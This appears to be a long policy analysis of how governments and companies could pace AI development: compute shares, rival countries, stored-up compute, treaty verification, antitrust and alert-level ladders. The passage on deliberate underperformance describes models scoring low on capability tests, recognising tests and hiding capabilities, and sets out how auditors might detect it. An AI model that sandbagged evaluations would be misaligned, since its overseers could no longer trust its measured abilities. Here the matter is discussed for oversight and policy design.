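These results come from an illustrative calibration and are weak evidence of how dangerous takeoff would be. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. If a year of safety research at 5% of compute is that useful, tripling its share will naturally help too. The model also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. It is mainly useful for comparing sources of compute under these assumptions.

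More surprisingly, the best rule for moving compute from customers to safety gives safety more than a third of the company's compute at the start, then lowers that share back to 5% about halfway through the rise in capability. Safety knowledge gained early makes all the later stages safer, and customers lose less early on because the company has fewer chips and worse models to offer them.

This is the opposite of ptd's rising minimum. The AI Futures Project's plan also rises, from 5% to 25%, but its low starting share is meant for a trial, so it could fit with Gan's result if the trial took place before takeoff. The project and Gan disagree more deeply about when safety research is most useful. The project thinks that highly capable AI systems late in takeoff could do much of it, while Gan's model assumes that better AI does not make safety research more productive. Waiting would make sense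 only if that productivity rose more than about threefold over takeoff, which does not seem impossible if AI is doing the research.

Whether capability research should also give up compute depends largely on what happens to its chips after takeoff. Slowing research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will no longer need. If customers could use nearly all of those chips, this delay loses more value than taking compute from customers now. Slowing research loses less value if the chips can't serve customers. In the baseline, the two options break even at a customer share of 63.5% after takeoff.

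Taking compute from capability research also becomes the better choice when research starts with more than about 64% of the total, because losing one percentage point from a larger share slows progress less. Anthropic may already be past that level. According to its accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and internal work. Short-run estimates of token demand suggest that extra compute may be worth little to customers who already have a lot, which is another reason to take it from research. Gan's baseline favours taking compute from customers, but the evidence about real companies somewhat favours taking it from research.

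The result is similar when customers are allowed to lose more services. If they could lose services worth 69% of what they would have received during takeoff, the best of the tested rules that take compute only from customers would leave a 30% chance of catastrophe. Allowing cuts to capability research would reduce that chance to 21%, with a delay of less than three months, even if customers could use all the freed chips.

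All of this assumes that a regulator can see how the company divides its compute and can enforce the shares. Gan also tests what happens if the regulator has to choose a constant rule before knowing how safety research works. Not knowing how productive safety research is makes very little difference, but not knowing whether it also advances capabilities could, in the baseline case, leave the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Trials that measured how much safety research speeds up capability research would therefore be useful even if nobody agreed on exactly where to draw the line between the two.

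## What do rivals and stored-up compute do to the time gained?

A rule that slows the leading company slows the frontier only until a rival overtakes it. Critics of pacing raise this objection about both companies and countries. Leavy puts it most bluntly in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Some supporters of pacing share the worry. Amodei wants to slow down but rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

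*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes two ways a developer can slow down alone. "Burning a lead" means slowing while still ahead, which can last only as long as the lead does. "Dropping out of the race" means slowing even though others will overtake, so the leader stops adding to the danger but the others continue.

How much time a country can gain by acting alone depends on how long its rivals would take to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

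### Do followers slow down too?

The second figure is larger because Chinese companies learn from American ones. They train their models on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would soon have less to copy.

Weak security is another reason to doubt that racing preserves a lead. American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government, so China might steal superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capabilities could even give the United States a larger lead when it matters most, provided that companies use the time to rush security improvements.

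The United States could also speed up again if China got close, and China might slow down too, for its own safety.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI consists of and how a small one turns into military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. The argument for racing leaves this unexplained, though the gap is smaller if the feedback loop is strong. If research went ten times faster, a six-month lead would cover as much progress as five years at the old pace.

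### Gan's model of a follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns the argument about followers into a model. A leading country and a follower both develop AI, and the follower's monthly progress has two parts:

progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, meaning everything the follower learns from the leader. Each month it closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap. If the leader halts when the gap is G, and the follower's own research moves at a constant speed a, the follower catches up after:

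T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

In Gan's model, a follower slows down as it catches up with a halted leader, because the leader produces nothing new and there is less left to learn from it as the gap closes. Near the end, the follower depends mostly on its own, slower research. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and draws about 81% of its initial progress from the leader. It needs 12 months to catch up, compared with six if it kept its initial speed.

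The 12-month figure does not independently confirm the AI Futures Project's estimate, because Gan took both the length of the lead and the catch-up time from it. The 81% is the amount of diffusion the model needs to reproduce those two numbers, and nobody has measured it. If catching up takes 12 months, a simpler version of the model gives 94% diffusion for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

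How quickly a follower catches up depends heavily on the balance between diffusion and its own research. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, and learned nothing from it, would catch up in 4.4 months. Halving diffusion in the main example would add about three months to the 12 months. Better security could achieve part of that reduction by making algorithms harder to steal. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, for example through limits on chip exports, would add a little over one month.

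A leader that slows down can stay ahead for longer than one that halts. In the main example, it stays ahead if it spends at least about 0.86% of its compute on capability research, far less than any of the proposed caps would allow. But its lead, measured as the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader halted, still shrinks. With a 5% research share, it falls from 12 months to a low of 4.5 months.

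### Which measures leave a country exposed?

Gan then compares several measures that only the leading country adopts, while the follower continues at full speed. A catastrophe can start in either country, so a measure may reduce the danger in the leading country while increasing the total danger.

If the follower is ignored, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the leading country's risk from the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% to 65%, and a waiting period lowers it to 68%. Once the follower is included, both make the total worse than a full-speed race:

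| What the leading country does | Total chance of catastrophe | Part that starts with the follower | Total if both countries finish takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Waiting period before research use | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Minimum compute shares (5% left for capability research, 25% for safety) | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |

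The ceiling and the waiting period do badly because they greatly slow the leader in the second half of the capability range. In the model, a racing leader crosses that half in about three months, and it holds three quarters of the danger at full speed. Slowing the leader there gives the follower time to almost catch up and enter the dangerous range itself, with a safety programme that learns half as fast as the leader's.

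Minimum compute shares spread the delay over the whole takeoff, so the leader spends less of that delay at high capability with the follower close behind. But the 41% chance of catastrophe also depends heavily on a quarter of compute going to safety. When Gan kept safety at 5% of compute and looked for the best constant research share that would preserve the lead, the chance of catastrophe was 57%.

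These results depend heavily on what happens when the first country finishes takeoff. In the first two columns of percentages, its success is assumed to end the danger from both countries, perhaps because it can use its AI to defend against the other's. Finishing first is then extremely valuable, so any measure that slows the leader late in takeoff looks bad. If the danger ends only when both countries have finished takeoff, the ceiling is about as bad as racing and the waiting period is slightly better.

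The level of risk, how it rises with capability and the follower's safety record are all assumptions too. The follower is also assumed to race regardless of what the leader does. The table is weak evidence of how large these risks are, but it shows that late delay has a downside. A waiting period slows research most late in takeoff, but if a rival is a few months behind, this is also when the leader has the most to lose by slowing down.

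A government could drop the rule once the rival got too close. This keeps the lead, but it may also release a lot of unused computing power at once.

### Stored-up compute

Companies keep installing chips while a rule holds back their research. In Gan's example, a company's total compute doubles every six months, so after a year without any capability research, the company has four times as much. At a research elasticity of 0.5, its capability research then restarts at twice its earlier speed.

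In Gan's formulas, a company that pauses for a year at the start delays the end of its takeoff by only about five months. The takeoff lasts about 11 months after the company restarts, so it finishes 23 months from the original start instead of 18. The second half of the capability range, where most of the danger is, takes about two months instead of three.

Safety researchers still get the extra five months before the most dangerous systems exist. But governments and auditors would have to keep track of a faster takeoff than they would have faced without the delay.

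AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis from the GPT-4 period, identifies two conditions for a limit on training compute to cause rapid progress later:

- The limit has to end suddenly, or companies have to find a way around it. This could happen because the rule expires, a court strikes it down or a foreign breakthrough alarms the government.
- Companies have to be able to catch up with where they would have been, instead of merely resuming at their old speed.

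The second condition probably holds only in part. A company learns from each generation of models how to train the next, so a huge training run goes better if the company did a smaller one a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, staff and useful data. A company that pauses loses some of this and cannot get it all back by switching on more chips. AI Impacts expects partial catch-up but does not estimate how much.

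The doubling in speed is therefore close to an upper estimate for that amount of compute. Investors who expected a long slowdown might also build fewer data centres, so less compute would accumulate.

A slowdown that lets research continue avoids most of the surge if it lasts through takeoff or ends gradually. Companies use part of each new batch of chips as it arrives and keep learning how to train larger models. AI Impacts suggests a limit that rises gradually or is eventually replaced by safety audits.

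A cap on research compute still leads to a surge if it is repealed abruptly. If the cap had cut the share of compute used for capability research from 66% to 15%, a sudden repeal would multiply research compute by 4.4 and roughly double the speed of research, about the same jump as after a one-year pause. The jump stays the same size whenever the repeal comes if the cap limits the share of compute, but it grows every month if the cap limits the amount. For example, if total compute doubles every six months, a company has 16 times its original compute after two years, and repealing a cap on the amount would make research about four times faster.

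A waiting period stores up less compute because training continues, but better AI researchers accumulate during the wait. Ending a nine-month wait could immediately quadruple the AI labour a company gets from the same chips.

Some ways of slowing AI hardly have this problem. AI Impacts gives the examples of making compute more expensive and slowing the spread of ideas. If companies never buy the extra chips, they don't have them when the policy ends.

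### If both countries slow down

A mutual slowdown removes the fear of losing the lead, at least while both sides comply. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries, with safety research continuing, leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, barely better than the 29% when only the leader pauses. But a mutual pause can last longer, because the leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for more than 12 months. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%.

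This assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger. If both have to finish, the 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, mostly because the follower's safety research is weaker. An agreement that also improved the follower's safety research would help a lot in that case.

Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland would therefore pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), also proposes coordinating with authoritarian governments, but as the last of three steps and only as far as it proves possible.

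Carlsmith argues that countries may be less tempted to cheat on an agreement than people assume. Suppose there is a 50% chance of human extinction if either of two countries races ahead and a 10% chance if neither does. A country that cheats gains power but adds 40 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, including its own citizens. Each country may therefore prefer to go slowly as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Carlsmith acknowledges that this reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger.

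Gan assumes the harder case, in which each country would cheat if it expected to get away with it. The payoffs in the example are:

- 2.5 for each country if both comply
- 1.0 for each if both race
- 3.2 for a country that secretly advances without the other responding in time

If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race. Suppose they do so with probability p. Cheating then pays 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p on average, which is no better than complying once p reaches 32%. Inspectors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of catching a violation to deter one. (At 32%, though, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two thirds of the time.)

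The lead measured in time shrinks during the pause, even though the visible gap in capability stays the same. Both countries keep adding compute, so a secret programme that starts later makes faster progress. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

The countries have to pay for more intensive inspections to keep the same chance of catching a violation in less time. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference in its payoff between complying and racing. At the inspection cost Gan chose, that amount pays for enough monitoring only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, and the agreement then costs more to police than it is worth to either country.

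The date moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never |
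| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the same model a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still finish takeoff first. When Gan uses the higher catastrophe risks from the main simulation in the game, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

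The same problem would arise with other numbers. AI Impacts points out that finding every training run above a fixed size gets harder as the world's total compute grows, though monitoring may also improve. Carlsmith adds that algorithmic research, which makes any hidden compute more powerful each year, is harder to monitor than chips. Gan's example has no hidden chips and no algorithmic progress before somebody cheats, so a real agreement might gain less time.

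One remedy would be to limit new chips as well as research. In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, so a joint limit on compute would stop it from shrinking. The limit would also leave less stored-up compute if the agreement failed, but customers and safety research would get fewer chips. The AI Futures Project compares unused compute under a long agreement to dry tinder, and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to address it. Unused compute is especially important for *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, because the frontier would stay paused for five years.

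### Who pays for a voluntary delay?

Companies in the same country have a similar problem. A company that delays a model bears most of the loss itself, while any reduction in risk benefits everyone, including its competitors. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

Acting alone can also reduce risk less than hoped. Suppose three equally dangerous companies together create the 75% risk in the AI Futures Project's example. If one dropped out and the other two continued as before, the risk would still be about 60%. The reduction might be even smaller, because the company most willing to stop is probably more careful than the others.

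Governments routinely require everyone to do something that nobody wants to do alone. A common rule solves much of this problem because no company has to fall behind its domestic competitors to comply. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international agreements.

The US government has not yet done this job. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord six AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a message to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

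The companies could agree on a pace among themselves, but competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei wrote in September that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. It also reports that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

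On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. They argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their complaint cites press reports and the executives' statements but no internal documents. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

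The companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reports the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debate whether an exemption is necessary, since existing law may already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel.

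The suspicion is reasonable, because a leader has a commercial interest in an agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. That commercial interest doesn't make the safety concern false, and even the lawsuit does not allege that it is false. But the interest is a reason to have somebody other than the companies set the terms.

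A law requiring every company to slow down would be safer for the companies than an exemption. The plaintiffs stress in their complaint that no agency compelled the companies to act as they did, and they could not say that about companies obeying a statute. A law would also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

The law could still favour whoever is ahead. If it capped capability research at 15% of each company's compute, a company with twice as much compute as its rival could also use twice as much for that research. Limiting both to the same absolute amount would help the smaller company catch up, but it would restrict the larger one more and give it a stronger reason to oppose the law.

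## Which response fits which level of alarm?

A law that binds every company still has to specify when each limit takes effect. Alert levels do this in advance by tying each sign of danger to a set response. Some AI companies already have something similar in their safety policies.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary document that sets capability thresholds and describes what the company plans to do at each one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the threshold for automated research:

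- Anthropic has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, so that one year brings two years of progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of this, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the second test is about overall progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's gain in productivity is several times larger than its gain in the speed of progress.

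On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in the second way, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, and it redacted its forecasts, so METR could not publish them.

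Anthropic's main plans at this threshold, as Zinner lists them, are:

- to record critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models
- to do ambitious security research
- to assess its models' alignment systematically, including by looking inside them and trying to provoke bad behaviour
- to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards
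- to report on all this, with outside review

These plans would make automated research safer and easier to inspect, but none of them directly limits its speed. They might slow it slightly by using staff and compute. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic slowed down a little within three weeks of its announcement, with the six-week training delay and the 14-day waiting period, neither of which is among the plans listed above. The company has also said explicitly that it may pause development even when its policy does not require it, so the policy leaves the decision to slow down to its leaders.

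OpenAI and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks also relied mostly on security and review at the lower levels. In OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model reached the "High" level for self-improvement if it helped every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. OpenAI then required stronger security. At the "Critical" level, fully automated AI research, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the framework set no slower pace between the two levels. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version had one threshold for substantially accelerating AI progress and another for automating the work of whole research teams. It called for stronger security and a safety case, including for large internal deployments.

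Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic published four versions between February and May 2026, so the 2025 rules are better evidence of the companies' general approach than of what they would do now.

Anthropic's October roadmap says that policies for stopping dangerous deployments may also need to address the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

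### Acting before anyone is sure

Judging by Anthropic's experience, a company may not know when it crosses a threshold. An earlier version of the policy, in force in February 2026, required a written case about the risks of misaligned models once a model reached a set level of research ability. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but found the possibility increasingly hard to rule out and the assessment more subjective than it would have liked. It wrote a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

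A report was a sensible response because it does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false. A year-long halt would be much harder to justify on the grounds that nobody could rule out a danger.

A precise threshold doesn't remove the problem. In August, Anthropic publicly put its acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of the same report that the factor was 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements, but under a strict rule it could decide whether a company had to act.

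The threshold also depends on why progress got faster. Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, while METR's figure is 80%. Even the lower share might count as substantial under Anthropic's policy, but a company that wanted to avoid a limit could argue about this for months. A government could instead act on the speed of progress, since fast progress leaves less time for oversight whatever its cause.

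### Four criteria

A regulator choosing a measure for a given level of alarm could ask four questions about it:

- **How long does it take to put in place?** A measure that needs 18 months of preparation is of little use if takeoff is about to begin and lasts 18 months.
- **What does it cost if the alarm is false?** Customers get better models later, and companies lose revenue and perhaps their lead.
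- **How easily can the government reverse it?** A rule may be easy to repeal and still leave a lot of stored-up compute.
- **At what stage of takeoff does the delay fall?** A month of delay before AI can do research may be worth less than a month when AI systems can help with safety work.

Mild measures suit low levels of alarm mainly because the alarm is more likely to be false. If there is a 10% chance that the alarm is right, a measure is worth taking only if its net benefit when the alarm is right is more than nine times its cost when the alarm is false. At a 50% chance, the benefit only has to exceed the cost. The Institute for Progress uses similar reasoning when it prefers policies with few downsides.

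The criteria often conflict. A temporary pause is quick to order but would needlessly hold up a lot of research if the alarm is false. A risk ceiling might hold up much less, because safe research could continue, but nobody yet knows how to run one.

Companies can reduce the conflict by building the system for logging and auditing their compute long before any cap applies. Leicht warns that without this sort of preparation, policymakers will later resort to a flawed version of pacing.

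### Compute caps and waiting periods compared

In late November, Lifland and Dean compared the two blunt limits the AI Futures Project has studied most. One is a cap on research compute, and the other is a waiting period or fixed capability ceiling for the models that do AI research.

They consider caps about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and say they could easily change their minds. If politics were no obstacle, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect later. They think the two are close enough that people should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

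The difference in timing follows from the earlier formulas. Suppose AI does all the research, and research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A cap that cuts the research share from 66% to 15% divides both AI labour and experiment compute by 4.4, so research is 4.4 times slower from the first day. A nine-month waiting period reduces only labour, by however much software efficiency improved in the last nine months.

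| Software efficiency has been doubling every | Slowdown from a nine-month wait | Slowdown from a 15% cap | Slowdown from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times | 4.4 times | 5.1 times |
| 9 months | 1.5 times | 4.4 times | 6.4 times |
| 4.5 months | 2.1 times | 4.4 times | 9.4 times |
| 2 months | 5.6 times | 4.4 times | 24 times |

On these assumptions, the waiting period is the stronger measure only when software efficiency doubles in less than about 2.3 months. The table covers the speed of research, not how long a company takes to train better models, and it treats total compute as fixed.

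Both measures have less effect while people still do much of the research. The waiting period may then do very little, but the cap still reduces the number of experiments. With the same amount of labour, the cap would slow research by a factor of about 1.9.

Combining the cap and the waiting period also protects against being wrong about how fast takeoff will be. If research never speeds up much, the cap accounts for most of the slowdown and the waiting period is a small burden. If research speeds up a lot, the waiting period becomes more restrictive without anyone having to notice the change and pass a new rule. But the last row of the table is close to a halt, so a government that used both measures might want a looser version of each.

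### When is a month of delay worth most?

Felipe Calero's *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* uses the idea of a "critical window", the range of capability just before AI becomes seriously dangerous, when preparation does the most good. In this window, researchers can experiment on systems much like the ones they are worried about, and those systems can do some of the safety research.

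Suppose, for example, that one measure adds five months before the window and one month inside it, while another adds one month before the window and five inside it. Both delay dangerous AI by six months. But if a month inside the window is worth three outside it, the first measure is worth eight months outside the window and the second is worth sixteen.

This favours measures that have most of their effect late and counts against a short early pause. If a company pauses for six months and then resumes at its old speed, it reaches the window six months later but passes through it just as quickly. If chips and better methods have accumulated during the pause, it passes through faster, as in Gan's example of a one-year pause.

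Calero therefore recommends starting to slow down before the window and continuing through it. One version is a growth limit on training compute.

Nobody knows where the best window for slowing down is, perhaps even while they are in it. There may be several windows for different risks. The best window may also move, because after enough time at one level of capability, researchers run out of useful things to do there and need a better model to learn more. Extra time helps only if people use it. A company that stays at a dangerous level without improving its security gives thieves longer to steal the model.

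Calero accepts that a full pause could still be right if danger rises very suddenly with capability or if there are no good warning signs. It could also be right if extra time is worth about as much early as late, or if the necessary preparation takes so long that only a pause could provide enough time.

The case for late delay is also unsettled. In Gan's model, it is better to put much more compute into safety research early, and slowing down late is risky if a rival is close behind. The value of the last few months depends on how much AI can contribute to safety research and whether anyone could trust the results.

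### Simple pause first, finer rules later

A ladder of alert levels usually runs from mild to severe. The AI Futures Project suggested the reverse in August, with a temporary pause as the first step:

1. Pause all improvement of frontier models.
2. Replace the pause with either minimum compute shares or a nine-month waiting period.
3. Move to a ceiling on risk, once outside assessors can estimate risk well enough.

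The order follows how much preparation each rule needs, and the rule that needs the least also happens to be the most severe.

A pause makes sense if danger is close and the finer tools aren't ready. The project would skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. Its members are confident that aggressive pacing should begin at about the Automated Coder milestone, but they disagree about whether to start immediately. Some think an immediate start would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. All want to start a moderate trial of pacing now, so that companies and officials learn how to do it.

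The plan is weakest between its first two steps. If the finer rules take longer than expected, the government has to extend an expensive pause or end it with nothing in place. Companies might also prepare for a pause by generating and saving a lot of training data. The pause can be shorter if auditors learn to check compute sooner.

### Conditional pacing

The Institute for Progress proposes an "if-then" version of pacing. A government would identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff away from those activities. The company could instead use them to serve customers, build new applications, or do research that makes AI safer or helps society withstand its effects.

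As with a waiting period, people who doubt that AI will ever speed up its own development have little reason to object to the rule, since they expect it never to apply.

The institute also differs from the AI Futures Project on how fast is too fast. It says that paced automated research might still bring much faster progress than today's. It mainly wants to avoid something like the jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos happening every week or every day. The AI Futures Project would slow companies down well before they reached that pace.

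The institute does not say what the thresholds should be, and most of the disagreement would return over that question. In August 2026, Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. Whether an if-then rule applied would have depended on whose figures the government used.

The institute asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress remained exponential. A threshold works best if a government has already chosen the response and has the power to order it. Otherwise, crossing the threshold only starts a debate. An incentive may also be too slow, because a company that expects to win a race could turn down a lot of money to stay in it.

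### Adjustable limits

Calero would put a hard cap on each company's total compute for research and development, with a tax on research compute just below the cap. The tax would rise with the amount of compute used, starting at a threshold high enough to spare small companies.

A cap suits a danger that appears suddenly above some level, because the government wants to stay safely below that level. A tax suits harms that grow gradually, such as disruption that society needs time to adapt to, and it lets the most valuable research continue. But as AI research becomes more valuable, companies will pay more to do it, so a fixed tax slows them less and less, though this also means less compute is stored up.

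Officials would tighten or loosen the limits as evidence came in. Companies with an approved safety case could have a higher cap, which would give them a commercial reason to do safety research. The higher caps would probably have to wait if Westover is right that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model.

Officials may be too slow to make these adjustments during a takeoff. Calero suggests automatic triggers that tighten a limit when a measurement passes a set value. Another option is a schedule, written in advance, that applies unless officials override it. Triggers could be based on how much AI raises researchers' productivity, how much compute goes to AI researchers, and how quickly test scores are rising, though none of these measurements is reliable enough on its own.

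One argument for starting early with a weak version is that it would be politically easier to make it stricter when necessary. The opposing argument is that a government with the power to slow AI research might use it when another tool would work better. An early version with a low maximum and an expiry date would partly address both concerns.

### Setting the limit by measured capability

The AI Futures Project would also raise or lower the minimum compute shares according to how capable frontier models are. To measure capability, it suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests that companies cannot train for. Auditors would have to test internal models too.

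Suppose a regulator wants a company to return to its old rate of progress. If progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, a company that has become r times as fast would have to divide its research compute by r². METR's central estimate of r for Anthropic is 1.9, so a 66% research share of compute would have to fall to about 18%.

The right share would be 29% at the low end of METR's confidence interval (1.5) and about 8% at the high end (2.8). This range is very wide for a limit that would move billions of dollars' worth of compute, and the square-root rule is also uncertain.

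The scores also arrive late. A new model reflects research that the company did months earlier, and evaluators then need time to study the model (eleven weeks in METR's case). Anthropic has told investors that it has failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. If the feedback loop is getting faster, a limit based on old scores will always be somewhat too loose. A regulator could allow for this by setting a stricter limit than the latest scores suggest, or by combining the limit with a waiting period, which doesn't require measuring speed.

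**Deliberate underperformance.** A limit that tightens when scores rise gives companies a reason to keep scores down, as does a waiting period based on capability. In either case, auditors could check for this by giving the model extra training on research tasks and searching the company's records, but the company might not show them its best version of the model.

A model might also underperform without anyone at the company wanting it to, in which case the company's records would contain no instruction to cheat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

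Auditors could compare a model's test results with its everyday work. A company that wants to speed up its research has to let its models do research well somewhere. If a model scores poorly but the company gives it difficult experiments and uses the results, the score is probably too low. This check is weaker against a model that also holds back at work, although such a model would speed up research less.

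### An illustrative ladder

The following three-level ladder is an illustration and not anyone's proposal. It combines measures from earlier sections and applies to each company separately.

| Level | Sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company trains frontier models and uses AI agents in its research | Verified compute disclosures every two weeks and a 14-day waiting period |
| 2 | Capabilities improve at twice the old pace on at least two of three agreed measures, whatever the cause | Capability research limited to 33% of compute and a 60-day waiting period |
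| 3 | The company reaches Automated Coder, or auditors can no longer rule it out | Capability research limited to 15% of compute and a nine-month waiting period |

A rough calculation shows how much the response at each level would slow capability progress if the alarm were false. It assumes that the company initially uses 66% of its compute for capability research, that the research elasticity of compute is 0.5, and that models improve by 15 index points a year, with each point raising research productivity by 9%.

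| Level | Progress lost in six months | Jump in research speed if the limits end at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9 days | 1.05 times |
| 2 | about 2.6 months | 1.7 times |
| 3 | about 4.9 months | 5.5 times |

Level 1 costs little and is easy to reverse. It hardly slows the company, but it creates the records that auditors need for the higher levels. A government could justify it even if it thought the danger unlikely.

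Level 2 is burdensome enough that the alarm should be fairly credible. Much of its delay would probably come before takeoff, when extra time may be less valuable. The main reasons to accept this early delay are that officials get practice with a real limit and that they may recognise Automated Coder too late.

Level 3 would apply when delay is likely to be most valuable, but the company would lose almost five months of progress out of six, nearly as much as under a full halt. A regulator who wanted something milder could use the cap without the waiting period, and the company would then lose about 3.1 months. The clause about auditors is deliberately strict because a company can always argue that its latest model still needs a few human engineers.

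The ladder's biggest weakness is the time it takes to put in place. Anthropic says it already expects to reach twice the old pace, and METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to that. If the ladder became law tomorrow, Anthropic might go straight to level 2 before it had a tested system for disclosing its compute. The government would then have to trust the company's figures for a while, send in embedded evaluators to check them by hand, or order a short pause until the auditors were ready. The AI Futures Project's reversed order makes the most sense in this situation.

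Coming down from level 3 also needs a plan. If the limits ended in one day, research would become about 5.5 times faster, or more if the company had added chips in the meantime. If the limits were eased in six monthly steps instead, research would speed up by about a third each month. Auditors could stop the process if something went wrong, provided the law let them go back up a level without a new vote.
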